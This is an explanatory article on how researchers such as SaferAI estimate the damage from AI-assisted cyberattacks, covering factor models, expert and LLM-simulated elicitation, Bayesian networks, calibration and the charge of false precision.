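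yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each step, such as entering a network, gaining higher privileges and moving to other machines. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

Murray and colleagues first estimate every factor for attackers who get no useful help from AI. Experts then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems come from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (based on 40 real vulnerabilities).

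Nine security experts estimated risks for one scenario, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom, then discussed and revised their estimates. A single round required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. In the post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI, the organisation behind the models, says one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

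To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. Drawing all the values from the same expert preserves any general optimism or pessimism in that expert's estimates, which would average out if each draw mixed experts.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected damage was above the no-AI level in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransom attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these falls partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones used for the no-AI case. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same, so part of the fall may not be an effect of AI.

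The simulated experts also differed from the human ones on the small-company scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total damage predicted by the humans could be more than ten times that predicted by the simulated experts. The humans' average lay above the middle half of the distribution, so a few extreme draws largely determined it.

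Murray and colleagues advise against using the totals for decisions, and SaferAI says it has not yet checked them against real incidents. Comparisons within one scenario may be more useful. In the small-company model, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining privileges than at moving between machines. With 2025 AI, they fail more often at moving between machines. This could help a defender decide which step to make harder.

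These models use ratio scales and keep a full range of outcomes, but they only partly account for dependence between factors. SaferAI makes the steps conditional on each other and lets the test score affect all the factors. It otherwise treats the factors as independent, so the model's total is too low if a highly profitable attack draws more attackers, because damage and frequency then rise together.

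A Bayesian network can represent more of these links. It is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from those that directly affect it, with a table giving the variable's probabilities for every combination of their values. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 25% of attacks succeed. A network that includes skill gives the correct figure, 34%, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for deciding when AI-related cyber risk has become too high, and uses phishing as its case study.

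These methods require more estimates. A variable that depends on five yes-or-no conditions needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a later review of a workshop with 22 specialists, calls the usual assumption of independence "rarely justified", but also notes that ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated. The participants also expected that, as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, researchers will lose the data on attacks without AI that they need for comparison.

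### Expert calibration

All these estimates depend on whether experts know how uncertain they are. An expert is well calibrated if about 90% of her 90% intervals contain the true value. Analysts can test calibration by asking for 90% intervals on questions whose answers are already known. A well-calibrated person who answers 20 such questions has a 4% chance of giving five or more intervals that miss the true value. Someone who misses eight is almost certainly giving intervals that are too narrow. Training consists largely of repeating the exercise with feedback.

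Overconfidence matters most for the least familiar risks. If the warehouse assessor's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, correcting for this raises the expected loss from outages from £234,000 to about £1 million. The expected loss from delivery errors rises only from £96,000 to £105,000.

As a related sign of good judgement, Murray and colleagues checked whether each of their nine experts gave wider ranges on questions where her best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges far more than others. The correlation measures consistency with the group, not accuracy, since all nine could be wrong. Some answers also suggested inattention. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

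To guard against overconfidence, the researchers asked experts for the lowest and highest plausible values and then for their confidence in that range, instead of asking for a 90% interval. An analyst can convert the answer to a 90% interval. If an expert is 70% sure that there are between 10 and 40 attackers, and the number is lognormally distributed, her 90% interval runs from about 7 to 60.

Calibration training is recommended in this field but is not yet routine. SaferAI lists it among the improvements its method needs, and reviewers of Wisakanto and colleagues' framework asked for calibration exercises before each assessment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes it as especially important for biological risks, where experts lack the decades of incidents they can base estimates on in cybersecurity.

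### The charge of false precision

Some people prefer ranks to guessed quantities because a figure such as $2 million a year looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without its range, while a rank of 4 looks like an opinion. Multiplying many guesses can also magnify a shared bias. If experts overestimate each of ten factors by 20%, the product is about six times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, and ten of that size would typically change the product by a factor of about 1.8. But experts who read the same reports probably share some of their errors.

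A rank often implies more precision than the assessor's knowledge supports. Suppose an assessor thinks the yearly chance of an accident could be anywhere from 0.1% to 30%. On a matrix with tenfold categories, she has to choose one, perhaps 1% to 10%. The register then shows a range spanning a factor of ten, although her own range spans a factor of 300. A colleague with good evidence for a chance between 2% and 4% would enter the same rank. If they recorded their intervals instead, a manager could see that more research could change the first estimate a great deal and the second very little.

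Wide intervals also make it easier for an assessor to admit that two risks have no clear order. If their ranges overlap almost completely, she can leave them unranked, as she would if neither dominated the other.

The objection applies more strongly to a single figure calculated from wide ranges. The expected loss from outages more than quadrupled when the assessor's confidence fell from 90% to 70%, whereas the chance of losing over £500,000 only doubled, from 11% to 22%. An average that depends so heavily on the upper tail should be reported with the range used to calculate it.

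A critic who commented on SaferAI's post accepted numerical estimates but doubted the value of splitting a risk into steps. He suspected that experts would do better if asked directly to estimate the total damage, because they could then allow for factors the model omits, such as defenders spending more as losses grow. He also argued that if experts agree on the steps but disagree on the total, they must disagree with the model, and that using only their estimates for the steps hides this disagreement.

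SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts who estimate a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They cited older studies in which splitting a question improved the estimates, but conceded that combining the answers might undo the gain. They hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to check the models. That seems the best answer, because a large gap between the two would show that either the model was incomplete or the experts had overlooked something.

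The researchers find encouragement in nuclear power. Before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, one technical adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Critics disputed its probabilities, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But because the study had estimated each step, it could identify seemingly minor events as the main contributors to the risk of an accident. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events.
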